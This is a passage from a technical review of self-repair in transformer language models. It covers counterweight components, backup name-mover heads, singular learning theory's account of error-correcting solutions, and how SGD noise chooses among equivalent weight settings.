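Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the vector that the core writes to the stream aligns with the fixed weights that each later direction uses to read it. Directions with better alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment predicts only which slopes are steeper, not their exact values or signs. It correlates about as well with the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model, and the two relationships are hard to separate because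 the slope is part of that contribution.

Many of the same directions respond in the base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning, so any explanation of the opposition has to start with pretraining.

### How far the law reaches

Ahmad and colleagues counted 68 of 81 directions as following the law because their slopes were reliably different from zero, whether or not a line fitted them well. The tests at the half doses check the shape of the response only weakly, because those doses lie between the fitted ones, where a line can roughly match a smooth curve. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error on the new measurements. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show that the response is linear. The data do show that most of these directions respond gradually, with no sign of a threshold at which they switch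 on.

Even this holds only within the range of values the core has for real statements. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off, and only 10 of the 68 directions still respond linearly. Some of the most striking results come from outside this range. For example, the Qwen neuron opposes the right verdict in the intact model and supports it by more than 4 logits only when the core is at a dose of −7.

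The choice of directions also limits the result. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights raise or lower words such as "true", "false" and "fake". They did this before running any doses, which protects against picking favourable results. However, components with less readable weights may behave differently, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes only this selection. The main experiments also cover only one task, with one answer at one position.

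Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the heads. They used two of the name movers as the core and measured the ten known heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The other six were five backup name movers and the third name mover.

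Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The response of the third, the negative head in layer 11, fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was reacting to head 10.7 rather than directly to the name movers. When they controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the response became nearly linear. That supports their explanation, although they looked for it only after the head had failed the test.

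### Does normalisation explain 30% or 4.5%?

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response they examined. The earlier estimate of around 30% measures something different, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Rushing and Nanda examined how far normalisation raises the correct token's logit after an ablation, which involves rescaling the whole logit, including what every surviving component adds to it. Ahmad and colleagues examined how far normalisation could account for the change in a single direction's contribution, which involves rescaling only that contribution. Scaling up a logit of 10 by 2% adds 0.2. Scaling up their main Gemma neuron's contribution on true statements, which is −1.42, by the same 2% changes it by only 0.03 and makes the opposition stronger. This neuron also went from opposition to support, which a positive scaling factor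 can't cause.

The interventions also differ, because deleting a component usually shortens the stream, while swapping in its value from another statement does not necessarily do so. With the core fully reversed, the scaling factor changed by less than 3% in five of the six cases measured and by 8% in the other. The study examined one neuron in each of three models, and the 4.5% comes from the most extreme dose. At a dose of −1, normalisation explained at most 0.6%.

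Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not contradict the earlier one, and that normalisation is a source of repair when researchers delete components. Counterweights are real, not an artefact of normalisation, but normalisation still contributes to the self-repair that most studies report. Their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation therefore can't be right for ordinary ablation experiments.

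### Standing opposition or dormant backups?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation removes opposition already present in the intact model and recruits nothing new. This seems to conflict with findings about the backup name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that they do not strongly oppose the right name in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues found that they already support it slightly.

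Part of the conflict comes from the word "counterweight". Ahmad and colleagues require only that a counterweight's slope be negative. Suppose a backup head contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.3 when the core is neutral. Its own contribution is 0.3 and its slope is −0.2, so it counts as a counterweight, although it supports the right answer throughout. Most readers would call it a backup. The negative slopes of five backup name movers show that these heads do more as the name movers' signal weakens, which nobody disputes, but not that they opposed the right name beforehand.

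The dose axis may also miss much of what backup heads do. At the midpoint, a name mover's output is the average of its outputs on two prompts with the names swapped. This average favours neither name but probably still contains some information about both. If backup heads respond to the absence of any copied name, as iterative inference suggests, the midpoint would not trigger their full response.

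The numbers are consistent with this. The slopes of the seven backup heads tested add up to −0.32, so neutralising the core should raise their combined contribution by about 0.32. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the contribution of the eight known backups rose by 1.11. The comparison is rough because they removed three name movers instead of adjusting two, and measured only direct effects. A direct test would compare deleting the name movers with adjusting them along the dose axis in the same experiment, using the same measure of the backups' contribution.

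The dose experiments are evidence against a sharp switch, but only for the directions where the researchers could measure a response. Ahmad and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not rule out other components that do nothing in the intact model and start working only after an ablation.

### Why would training build components that oppose each other?

If most self-repair comes from components that always counteract others, the question of how gradient descent could train idle backups largely disappears. A counteracting component affects the output every time the model runs, so it affects the loss, and gradient descent can strengthen or weaken it.

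It is then unclear why a network would learn components that oppose each other. If one component always adds 10 to a logit and another always subtracts 7, a single component that adds 3 would do the same job with less weight. Opposition is useful only if the second component contributes something the first lacks, such as information about when the first is likely to be wrong. Head 10.7 fits this description because it lowers the loss by suppressing words that the model is about to repeat. The counterweights in the true-or-false task may be similar. Across the directions where Ahmad and colleagues could estimate the core's share of the contribution in the intact model, the median was only 39%, and the rest came through other routes. But they did not test whether these counterweights improve the model's predictions, and McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why language models form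 copy-suppressing heads.

A component that cancels a fixed proportion of another's output does not make a network more tolerant of errors. If the first component adds 9 instead of 10, the second subtracts 6.3 instead of 7, and the total is 2.7 instead of 3, which is still 10% too low. The layers in the iterative inference example reduce the error because each has its own access to the right answer. If the first layer adds 3.6 instead of 4, the next two add 2.2 and 1.1, and the model ends at 6.9 instead of 7. The error falls from 10% of the first layer's output to less than 2% of the total.

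In both cases the later components have negative slopes, so the slope alone can't show whether a network corrects its errors. The cases differ in the later components' own contribution, which is zero for the fixed counterweight and positive for the layers that encode the target. Ahmad and colleagues found some directions with a positive contribution. One in Mistral supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 with the core neutralised. However, the strongest counterweights they found in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral work against the right verdict even when the core is neutral, presumably because they also oppose what other components contribute. These counterweights produce self-repair after an ablation, but they seem to do more to limit the model's confidence than to recover the right answer.

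## Why degenerate regions of the loss landscape could favour error correction

Two solutions that make the same predictions have the same loss, so the loss alone can't explain a preference for the more error-tolerant one. In singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, the preference may come from the volume of nearby parameter settings that predict almost as well. Bayesian learning gives more weight to a solution surrounded by many such settings, and a computation that tolerates small errors in its own parameters should have more of them. Murfet's work on error-correcting programs makes this precise for idealised computers. Extending it to the self-repair seen in transformers takes several more steps, some of which are weak.

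### Free energy and the volume of good solutions

Bayesian learning doesn't select a single parameter setting. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over all settings, and multiplies each setting's prior density by the probability that the setting gives to the observed data. Rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1 produces the posterior. Before rescaling, the total for a region $R$ of parameter space is

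$$Z(R) = \int_R \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\, dw$$

Here $\varphi$ is the prior density, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_n(w)$ is the average loss of the parameter setting $w$ on those examples. The region's free energy is $-\log Z(R)$, so a region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability.

Watanabe's formula approximates the free energy when $n$ is large. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give it in full:

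$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

Here $w_0$ is the best setting in the region, and $O(1)$ stands for terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The first term measures how well the region fits the data, and the second contains the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is lower for more degenerate solutions. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, equal to 1 in simple cases. Its term grows so slowly that people often shorten the formula to $F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$.

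The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the limit on excess loss is lowered. Let $K(w)$ be the loss at $w$ minus the loss at $w_0$. The volume of settings with $K$ below $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. With $n$ examples, the factor $e^{-nK}$ gives almost no weight to settings whose excess loss is much larger than $1/n$, which leaves a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of that volume is $\lambda \log n$, the second term of the formula.

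If the loss curves upwards in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so each parameter contributes 1/2. A parameter that can change freely without affecting the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. Parameters in neural networks can also contribute an amount between 0 and 1/2.

Suppose that the excess loss $K$ grows as $w^2$ near one solution and as $w^4$ near another. It stays below one millionth when $w$ is within 0.001 of zero for the first solution, and within about 0.032 for the second. As the loss threshold $\varepsilon$ falls, the widths of these regions shrink as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second. If both solutions have equal loss and there are $n$ = 1,000,000 examples, the posterior favours the second by about $n^{1/4}$, or 32 to 1. This estimate ignores constant factors, but integrating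 $e^{-nK}$ exactly gives about the same ratio.

A very small difference in loss can cancel this advantage. The two free energies differ by $\tfrac14 \log n$, which is about 3.5, so they would be equal if the first solution's average loss were 3.5 millionths lower. Murfet and Troiani (2025) point out in *Programs as Singularities* that a slightly wrong solution with a small $\lambda$ can dominate while data are scarce. If its average loss is 0.001 higher and its $\lambda$ is 5 lower, it has the lower free energy until there are about 55,000 examples. They also warn that the smaller terms in the formula may matter a lot, and they treat $\lambda$ as only a starting point.

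We can also understand $\lambda$ as how precisely a solution must be specified. If the prior allows any $w$ between −1 and 1, locating $w$ to within 0.001 takes about 10 bits, while locating it to within 0.032 takes about 5. Troiani and Murfet connect this to the theory of program length. They construct a single program that picks a cell of parameter space at random, divides it into ever smaller cells as it runs, and generates each data point from the centre of the current cell. The program's probability of producing any given data is within a factor of about 5 of the probability assigned by Bayesian learning. It follows that $\lambda \log n$ appears in an upper bound on how many bits an ideal universal code needs for the data. This is only an upper bound, so some other program might describe the data in fewer bits.

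### A program that survives misreadings

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of rules. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's table from a tape and follows the rules in it. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread entries in the table, and treat the probabilities of the possible misreadings as the parameters $w$. An ordinary program is the point where all these probabilities are zero. The universal machine samples afresh each time it consults an entry, so it may read the same entry correctly once and wrongly the next time.

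A preference for error correction then follows in a few steps. Take a program that gives the right answer on every input, and suppose the machine misreads one of its entries with a small probability $x$. If the program survives any $C$ misreadings of that entry, a wrong answer requires at least $C+1$ of them. Because the misreadings are independent, the probability of a wrong answer grows no faster than $x^{C+1}$. In Murfet and Troiani's model, the excess loss is comparable to the square of this probability, meaning that it lies between two fixed multiples of the square. The excess loss therefore grows no faster than $x^{2(C+1)}$, which gives

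$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{2(C+1)}$$

If a single misreading of an entry can change the program's answer, $\lambda$ for that entry is at most 1/2. The bound falls to 1/4 if the program tolerates one misreading, and to 1/6 if it tolerates two. *Simple versus Short* gave a looser bound of 1/3 for one tolerated misreading. When the noise affects $d$ parameters instead of one, the bound becomes $d/(2(C+1))$, where $C$ is the number of misreadings the program tolerates.

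A majority vote shows where the higher exponent comes from. A machine that reads an entry once goes wrong with probability $x$. If it reads the entry three times and takes the majority, it goes wrong only if at least two of the readings are wrong, which has probability

$$3x^2(1-x) + x^3 = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

When $x$ is 0.01, the single read fails once in 100 attempts and the vote about three times in 10,000. Squaring these probabilities gives a loss of $x^2$ for the single read and about $9x^4$ for the vote, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 for the single read and 1/4 for the vote, as in the earlier example. With a million examples, the constant 9 reduces the vote's advantage from a factor of about 32 to about 19.

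The squared loss arises because Murfet and Troiani mix a little random guessing into both the true answers and the model's predictions, so no answer is completely certain. A small deviation from a probability strictly between 0 and 1 raises the expected loss in proportion to its square. If the true answers were completely certain, a probability $p$ of a wrong answer would give a loss of $-\log(1-p)$, which is about $p$ when $p$ is small. The single read would then have a $\lambda$ of 1 and the vote a $\lambda$ of 1/2, so the vote would keep its advantage, although the exact exponents would change.

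The argument concerns errors in a program's own code, which corresponds to a network's weights. A comment under *Simple versus Short* sums it up differently, saying that training tends to select programs that are robust to errors in their inputs, but the input is always exact in Murfet and Troiani's model.

### Tolerance through disuse, and what the proof leaves out

Murfet and Troiani analyse a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They run it for two steps on six short inputs. The universal machine can misread the six rules in the small machine's table in 30 ways, and 24 of these errors don't change any answer when they occur once. If noise can cause only these 24 errors, the bound on $\lambda$ is 24/4, or 6. It would be 12 if the program could not tolerate a single error.

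Most of the 24 errors, however, are harmless only because they don't affect anything the answer depends on. The machine never starts on a blank square, so misreading what to write on one makes no difference. Once it has found an A, the symbol it writes no longer matters. Murfet and Troiani's definition counts these errors as corrected because the answer stays right, even though nothing detects or repairs them. A parameter that the program never uses adds nothing to $\lambda$, while one protected against single errors can still add as much as 1/4. A preference for low $\lambda$ therefore favours unused parameters as well as error correction, and in a transformer a low $\lambda$ could come from idle heads as easily as from backup heads.

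The same machine also contains a real case of error correction. Under one rule, it accepts the string when it reads an A. If the input begins with A and the machine misreads this rule in the first step, it is still on the A in the second step and can apply the rule again. On the input BA, it reaches the A only in the last step, so a misreading there produces a wrong answer. BA is the only one of the six equally likely inputs on which this happens, so the loss grows as about $x^2/6$. The exponent is still 2, so the rule's $\lambda$ is still 1/2. If an error affects the answer on fewer inputs, the loss falls by a constant factor, but $\lambda$ doesn't fall unless the error no longer affects the answer on any input.

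Any program is vulnerable to an error in its final step, because no later step can correct it. A majority vote also fails if the machine misreads the rules for counting the votes. Murfet and Troiani therefore prove their bound only for noise in a chosen set of entries, with the rest of the program protected. They don't claim that adding error correction lowers $\lambda$ when every entry can be wrong. But training changes every weight in a transformer, including those in the later heads and MLP layers that do the repair.

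The result also depends on how errors enter the computation. Murfet and Troiani say that another universal machine could give the same program a different geometry, and that they expect no deep relation between geometry and internal structure for most ways of making programs continuous. A neural network has its own parameterisation, and nobody has shown that small changes in its weights act like misreadings of a program.

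One especially important difference is that the Turing machine draws a new error each time it reads an entry, while an error in a network's weight stays the same for the whole forward pass. If a network ran the same weights three times and took a vote, it would make the same mistake three times. To benefit from voting, it needs separate copies of the weights, and those copies also have to be right.

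### From removing a head to changing its weights

To apply the argument to transformers, one would have to argue that a model which survives the removal of a head tolerates changes to its weights, that this tolerance lowers $\lambda$ and therefore the free energy, and that SGD, like Bayesian learning, tends to end up where the free energy is low.

A model can survive the removal of a head without being especially tolerant of small changes to the head's output. The learning coefficient depends only on the loss very close to the solution, and removing a head takes the model far away from it. Suppose we multiply a head's output by $s$, where 1 leaves it intact and 0 removes it, and the excess loss is $s^2(1-s)^2$. The excess loss is then zero both with the head and without it. Near $s = 1$, though, it grows as $(1-s)^2$, so that direction still has a $\lambda$ of 1/2, which means the model has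 no special tolerance of small changes there.

Real models don't seem to be this extreme, because the backups and counterweights researchers have measured mostly respond gradually as a signal weakens. If later components respond even to small changes, self-repair should make the loss flatter near the solution.

But flattening the loss doesn't by itself lower $\lambda$. Suppose that changing a weight shifts a head's contribution by $\delta$, and that later components always offset 70% of the shift. The output changes by $0.3\delta$, so a loss that would have grown as $\delta^2$ grows as $0.09\delta^2$. The range of changes that keeps the loss below a given level is 3.3 times as wide, but the exponent is still 2 and $\lambda$ is still 1/2. The wider range lowers the free energy by $\log 3.3$, about 1.2, however much data there is. To reduce $\lambda$, the later components would have to cancel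 the shift to first order, leaving an error proportional to $\delta^2$ or smaller. Murfet's argument depends on a higher exponent, so it doesn't cover partial repair, which is mostly what researchers have measured. A wider valley could still affect SGD.

Counterweights like the one in the earlier pair make the intact computation less tolerant of changes to the weights, even though they leave $\lambda$ unchanged. In that pair, one component adds 10 to a logit and the other removes 70% of that. The pair has the same $\lambda$ of 1/2 as a single component that adds 3, because only the total has to be right. Raising the 10 by a tenth changes the total by 0.3, as the same relative change would for the single component. But raising the 70% by a tenth, to 77%, changes the total by 0.7.

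Nor does a low $\lambda$ imply that a model will survive ablation. Suppose two heads contribute $a$ and $b$, and the loss depends only on whether they add up to 2:

$$K = (a + b - 2)^2$$

The heads have two parameters between them but only one constraint, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 1/2 however the total is split. If each head contributes 1, removing either one leaves half of the total, but if one contributes 2 and the other nothing, removing the first leaves nothing. The learning coefficient alone therefore does not favour spreading the computation over several heads.

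### What a backup costs

A backup might not lower $\lambda$ even if it makes a computation more tolerant, because the backup has its own parameters. The majority vote is an example. In the table, $x$ is the probability of misreading a single entry, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the probabilities of misreading three separate entries. The loss is again comparable to the square of the probability of a wrong answer.

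| Arrangement | Probability of a wrong answer | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, read once | $x$ | 1/2 |
| One entry, read three times, majority vote | $3x^2 - 2x^3$ | 1/4 |
| Three entries, each read once, majority vote | $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$ | 3/4 |
| Two entries, either one sufficient | $x_1x_2$ | 1/2 |

Voting over three separate copies leaves less low-loss volume than using a single entry. Keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ typically requires each of the three misreading probabilities to be below about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which gives a volume of about $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. A single entry must be more accurate, with a misreading probability below about $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, but its volume is also about $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, which is larger. Murfet and Troiani's bound for three parameters and one survived error also gives an exponent of 3/4. At a million examples,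 and ignoring constants, the posterior would favour the single entry over the three copies by about 32 to 1, the reverse of the result for repeated reads.

The last row of the table is closer to a backup head, since the answer is right if either copy works. The second copy doesn't change $\lambda$, but it raises the multiplicity $m$ from 1 to 2, which lowers the free energy by about $\log\log n$. If every misreading probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, this favours having the backup by about 8 to 1 at a million examples, which is a real but weak preference for redundancy. It also assumes that something always selects the working copy without adding to the free energy. If the selector needed one more parameter with a $\lambda$ of 1/2, the odds in favour of the backup would fall by a factor of about 1,000.

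The result changes if the backup is also used for something else, as the backup name movers are on ordinary text. Suppose other text requires the backup to be accurate, while the primary component has no other use. If neither can replace the other, both must be accurate and their combined $\lambda$ is 1. If the backup can fully replace the primary, only the backup has to be accurate, and $\lambda$ falls to 1/2. At a million examples this is an advantage of about 1,000 to 1, which is large enough to outweigh the penalty for adding a simple selector. But if other text requires both components to be accurate, the backup's ability to replace the primary doesn't lower $\lambda$, because both must still be accurate.

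Free energy could therefore favour reusing an existing skill as a backup, but rarely favours building a component only as a spare. Even when a skill is reused this way, the backup removes the need for the primary to work well. In the last example, the primary could gradually stop working without raising the loss, leaving the model with one working component instead of two. To explain why GPT-2 small keeps several heads that can copy the right name, one would also have to show that each of them still contributes something the others don't.

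### Whether gradient descent follows the Bayesian preference

Even if every step so far holds for some form of self-repair, the result would describe the Bayesian posterior, whereas language models are trained with SGD. The posterior depends only on the model, the prior and the data, but the parameters SGD finds also depend on where it starts and the path it takes. According to a reply in the discussion under *Simple versus Short*, there is currently no equivalent of Watanabe's formula for the probability that SGD ends at a given parameter setting.

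Gradient descent without noise gives no general reason to expect the two to agree. It stops once it reaches a flat region of minimum loss, because the gradient there is zero. It doesn't explore the region or compare its volume with that of others. A large region may be easier to find, but a small one may be easier still if it is close to the starting point.

A related idea, the volume hypothesis, holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more volume than those that don't. If so, the choice of optimiser hardly matters. Researchers have tested this by comparing gradient descent with "guess and check", which redraws all the weights at random until they fit the training data. Guess and check is a simple form of Bayesian learning, because it samples from the prior and keeps only the settings that fit.

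Experiments disagree on whether gradient descent generalises better than guess and check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment, and in their own tests guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

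Alexander and colleagues therefore studied a simpler problem that allows proofs. The network is a chain of matrices multiplied together, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. It has to reconstruct an unknown matrix of low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns determine all its entries. The network is trained on a limited number of measurements of this matrix and tested on predicting measurements it has not seen.

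Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the network becomes wider, for linear networks and for some nonlinear ones. In the limit of infinite width, it does no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the data. The entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave almost like independent random numbers, so matching some measurements doesn't help predict the others. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can solve such problems well. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, theirs is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

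Depth had the opposite effect. For linear networks with a suitably scaled prior, they proved that guess and check improves as layers are added, until it generalises perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth they tried. So guess and check can match gradient descent in deep, narrow networks and do much worse in wide ones, even on a problem this simple. Transformers are both deep and wide, and the proofs don't cover them.

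These results do not test free energy directly. Alexander and colleagues vary the size of the network with the amount of data fixed, whereas Watanabe's formula describes a fixed network as the data grows. They also compare how well the solutions generalise, without measuring their redundancy or their $\lambda$. But their results do show that gradient descent need not find a typical solution, even when the solutions that fit the data fill a large volume. In the wide networks, it found solutions that random sampling almost never reaches. It might therefore find error-correcting solutions more or less often than the posterior would suggest.

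SGD can also be more selective than free energy. In Arditi and colleagues' network, two numbers must multiply to 1. Every pair that fits has a $\lambda$ of 1/2, because there is one constraint on two parameters. The low-loss valley is about 7 times as wide around the pair 1 and 1 as it is around 10 and 0.1. The posterior would therefore favour a short stretch of the valley near the balanced pair by about 7 to 1 over an equal length near the other pair, but it would still spread along the valley however much data there was. SGD settles only at balanced pairs. Neither $\lambda$ nor the width of the valley explains such an exact choice, so the likely source is the training process itself, particularly the random differences between batches.

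## How the noise in stochastic gradient descent chooses among equivalent solutions

SGD moves in discrete steps, each based on a different random batch of data, and together the discreteness and randomness act much like an extra penalty in the loss. This penalty can differ between solutions that fit the data equally well, so it can determine which of them training reaches. Whether it favours self-correcting networks depends on how their parts combine and on how noisy the training targets are.

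### The penalty on large gradients

If the step size were infinitely small, the parameters would slide continuously down the loss landscape, always in the steepest direction. Real gradient descent computes the slope at one point and follows it for a whole step, although the slope changes on the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the effect of this difference. They showed that gradient descent on a loss $L$ stays close to the continuous path for a slightly different loss:

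$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L$ is the gradient over all the training data. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2/2$, whose gradient is $\theta$, and the step size is 0.2. From $\theta = 1$, one step of gradient descent reaches 0.8, whereas moving continuously down the gradient for a time of 0.2 reaches about 0.819. Adding the penalty changes the loss to $0.55\,\theta^2$, and moving continuously down that loss for the same time reaches about 0.803, much closer to 0.8.

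This penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't change which solutions are minima, but it does change the path training takes. When a network has many equally good solutions, a different path can end at a different one. In a model that multiplies its input by two weights, Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps led to pairs of smaller weights, where the loss landscape is flatter. They also reported that image classifiers trained with larger steps tolerated random changes to their weights better.

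SGD uses only a batch of the data at each step, so the penalty applies to the gradient of each batch. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, average it over the random batches and call the resulting total the entropic loss:

$$F = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell_B\|^2$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over batches $B$. If a batch contains $|B|$ independent examples, this average has two parts:

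$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell_B\|^2 = \|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{1}{|B|}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell - \nabla L\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. The term $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is the full-batch penalty. The other term measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. It can stay positive at a minimum of $L$, because there the gradients of individual examples cancel on average without each being zero.

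In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) derived a similar penalty for the usual practice of shuffling the data and using each example once per pass. Their formula describes the average over all orders of the batches, not any single training run. It also assumes that the step size multiplied by the number of batches per pass is small, an assumption they call an extreme approximation.

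Ordinary networks show some sign of the penalty. When Ziyin and colleagues reduced the step size partway through training an image classifier, the gradients grew, as expected if the larger steps had been keeping them small.

### Why SGD settles at the balanced pair

The network that Arditi and colleagues trained to return its input has noisy targets. Each target is the input $x$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$, so the best possible prediction is $x$ itself. In the one-dimensional version, with multipliers $w_1$ in the first layer and $w_2$ in the second, any pair whose product is 1 misses the target by exactly $\varepsilon$, and the gradient of the squared error is

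$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = -2\varepsilon w_2 x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2} = -2\varepsilon w_1 x$$

If $x$ and $\varepsilon$ both have a variance of 1, squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell\|^2 = 4\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

This value is 17 at (2, 0.5). It is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it is 8. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached the curve where $w_1w_2 = 1$, then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

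In this small network, the drift follows an exact rule. Suppose that the prediction misses by $r$ on some step, and let $k = 2\eta r x$. The step adds $kw_2$ to $w_1$ and $kw_1$ to $w_2$, which changes the gap between their squares as follows:

$$w_1^2 - w_2^2 \;\to\; (1 - k^2)\,(w_1^2 - w_2^2)$$

As long as the steps are small, any error, positive or negative, shrinks the gap. At the step size of 0.01 that Arditi and colleagues used, $k^2$ averages 0.0004 along the curve, so the gap halves about every 1,700 steps. With infinitely small steps, the $k^2$ term would vanish and the gap would keep its initial value.

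At the balanced pair, both weights have an average squared gradient of 4. When the weights are 2 and 0.5, it is 1 for the first and 16 for the second. Ziyin and colleagues prove a more general version for deep networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They show that without weight decay, every layer has the same average squared gradient at any local minimum of the entropic loss.

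Noise that is equally strong everywhere doesn't have this effect. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, studied a similar two-weight network under Langevin dynamics, which adds noise of this kind. Without weight decay, the weights escape along the valley towards infinity. SGD's noise is weakest at the balanced pairs, and this variation makes the weights drift towards them. This fits the earlier contrast with the Bayesian posterior, since Langevin dynamics is a standard model of Bayesian sampling.

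### Uneven noise, depth and weight decay

When the input is a list of numbers, each layer multiplies it by a matrix. Arditi and colleagues found that if the label noise is equally strong in every direction, SGD settles on a solution in which the first layer rotates or reflects the input and the second layer undoes that change. In the simplest solution, both layers leave the input unchanged, but SGD doesn't generally find it because every rotation has the same penalty.

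Uneven noise also changes how much each layer scales each direction. The first layer's gradient contains the label error passed back through the second layer, so shrinking the noisiest directions in the second layer reduces the gradient noise. The first layer then has to enlarge those directions to keep the overall function the same. The theory predicts that the first layer multiplies each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance, with the average variance set to 1, and the trained networks followed this rule closely. For example, a direction with four times the average variance grows by a factor of 1.41 in the first layer and shrinks by the same factor in the second.

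This makes the network less tolerant of errors in its weights. Tolerance is greatest when both layers multiply by 1, because the curvature of the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared factors. That sum is 2 when both factors are 1 and 2.5 in the noisy direction, where the loss is therefore 25% more sharply curved.

The effect can be much larger. Ziyin and colleagues derived a formula for the total curvature at the solution that the entropic loss favours in a two-layer linear network. If the network has to return two numbers unchanged, and the label noise is 100 times weaker in one than in the other, the formula gives 2.3 times the lowest possible curvature. This ratio has no upper limit as the noise becomes more uneven. They conclude that SGD has no inherent preference for flatness, although it favours the flattest solution when the noise is even. They suggest that language may be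 a difficult case because some words are far more predictable than others.

In networks with three to five layers, Arditi and colleagues found effects of uneven noise only in the first and last layers. The layers between them rotated the input and scaled every direction equally.

Weight decay favours layers that add nothing. Under even noise, it usually brings the network close to that simplest solution. Under uneven noise, the result is a compromise between weight decay and the noise penalty. If the two have equal coefficients, the factor of 1.41 in the example falls to about 1.31. Stronger weight decay brings the factor closer to 1, but never exactly to 1.

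### The same function with different parameters

Arditi and colleagues then wrote each layer's learned matrix as the product of two matrices, $W = AB$. The network can still compute the same functions, but the gradient for each matrix now contains the other as a factor, so when both are zero, neither has any gradient noise. The penalty is therefore zero when all the learned matrices are zero, and positive at every other exact solution.

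SGD found this solution without weight decay. With even noise, the learned contributions of the two layers added up to only 0.16% of the size of the input, compared with 91% in the original network. In networks with ReLU neurons, the figures were 0.28% and 87%. The noise in SGD can therefore shut down parts of a network that aren't needed to compute the function, but whether it does depends on how the parameters enter the computation.

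The entropic loss doesn't always predict where SGD ends up. In a two-dimensional test, the trained weights were further from the prediction when the directions of greatest variation in the inputs and the label noise were 45 degrees apart than when they were parallel or perpendicular. Smaller steps did not remove the discrepancy. Arditi and colleagues used plain SGD with a constant step size and fresh data at every step, and they leave momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, and adaptive optimisers to future work.

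That gap matters for language models because developers usually train them with Adam, an adaptive optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the finite-step correction for Adam involves the sum of the gradients' absolute values instead of their squares. The correction can penalise this sum, depending on the settings and the stage of training, but it typically works against reducing the sum. The penalty in plain SGD may therefore have no equivalent in the models where researchers have measured self-repair, or Adam's correction may even have the opposite effect.

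### What the penalty would do to counterweights and backups

The identity study shows how SGD divides a function among layers, but it doesn't show that SGD builds backups. It is still relevant to counterweights because each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. At the pair 2 and 0.5, the first layer adds $x$ to make the sum $2x$, and the second subtracts half of that to return it to $x$. Ablating the first layer would reduce the output from $x$ to $0.5x$, although the layer's direct effect was $x$. Under the usual formula, the other $0.5x$ would count as self-repair. The noise in SGD removes this unnecessary counterweight, since at the pair 1 and 1 neither layer adds anything and there is nothing to repair.

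Uneven noise has the opposite result. In the direction with four times the average noise, the first layer adds $0.41x$ and the second subtracts the same amount. Ablating the first layer lowers the output by only $0.29x$, so about 29% of its direct effect would count as self-repair. The layers oppose each other only because this reduces gradient noise, and the opposition doesn't improve the predictions or protect against damage.

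This is one possible reason training might produce opposing components. However, the opposition disappears in a factored network, where each learned matrix is a product of two others. An attention head also acts on the stream through a product of two matrices, one that reads and one that writes, so the factored network is probably the closer comparison.

The effect on backups depends on how components combine. Suppose two heads contribute $a$ and $b$ to an output, and only their sum matters. Noise in the target then produces the same gradient for both. The penalty is the same whether both heads contribute or only one does, so it does not push SGD toward creating a backup.

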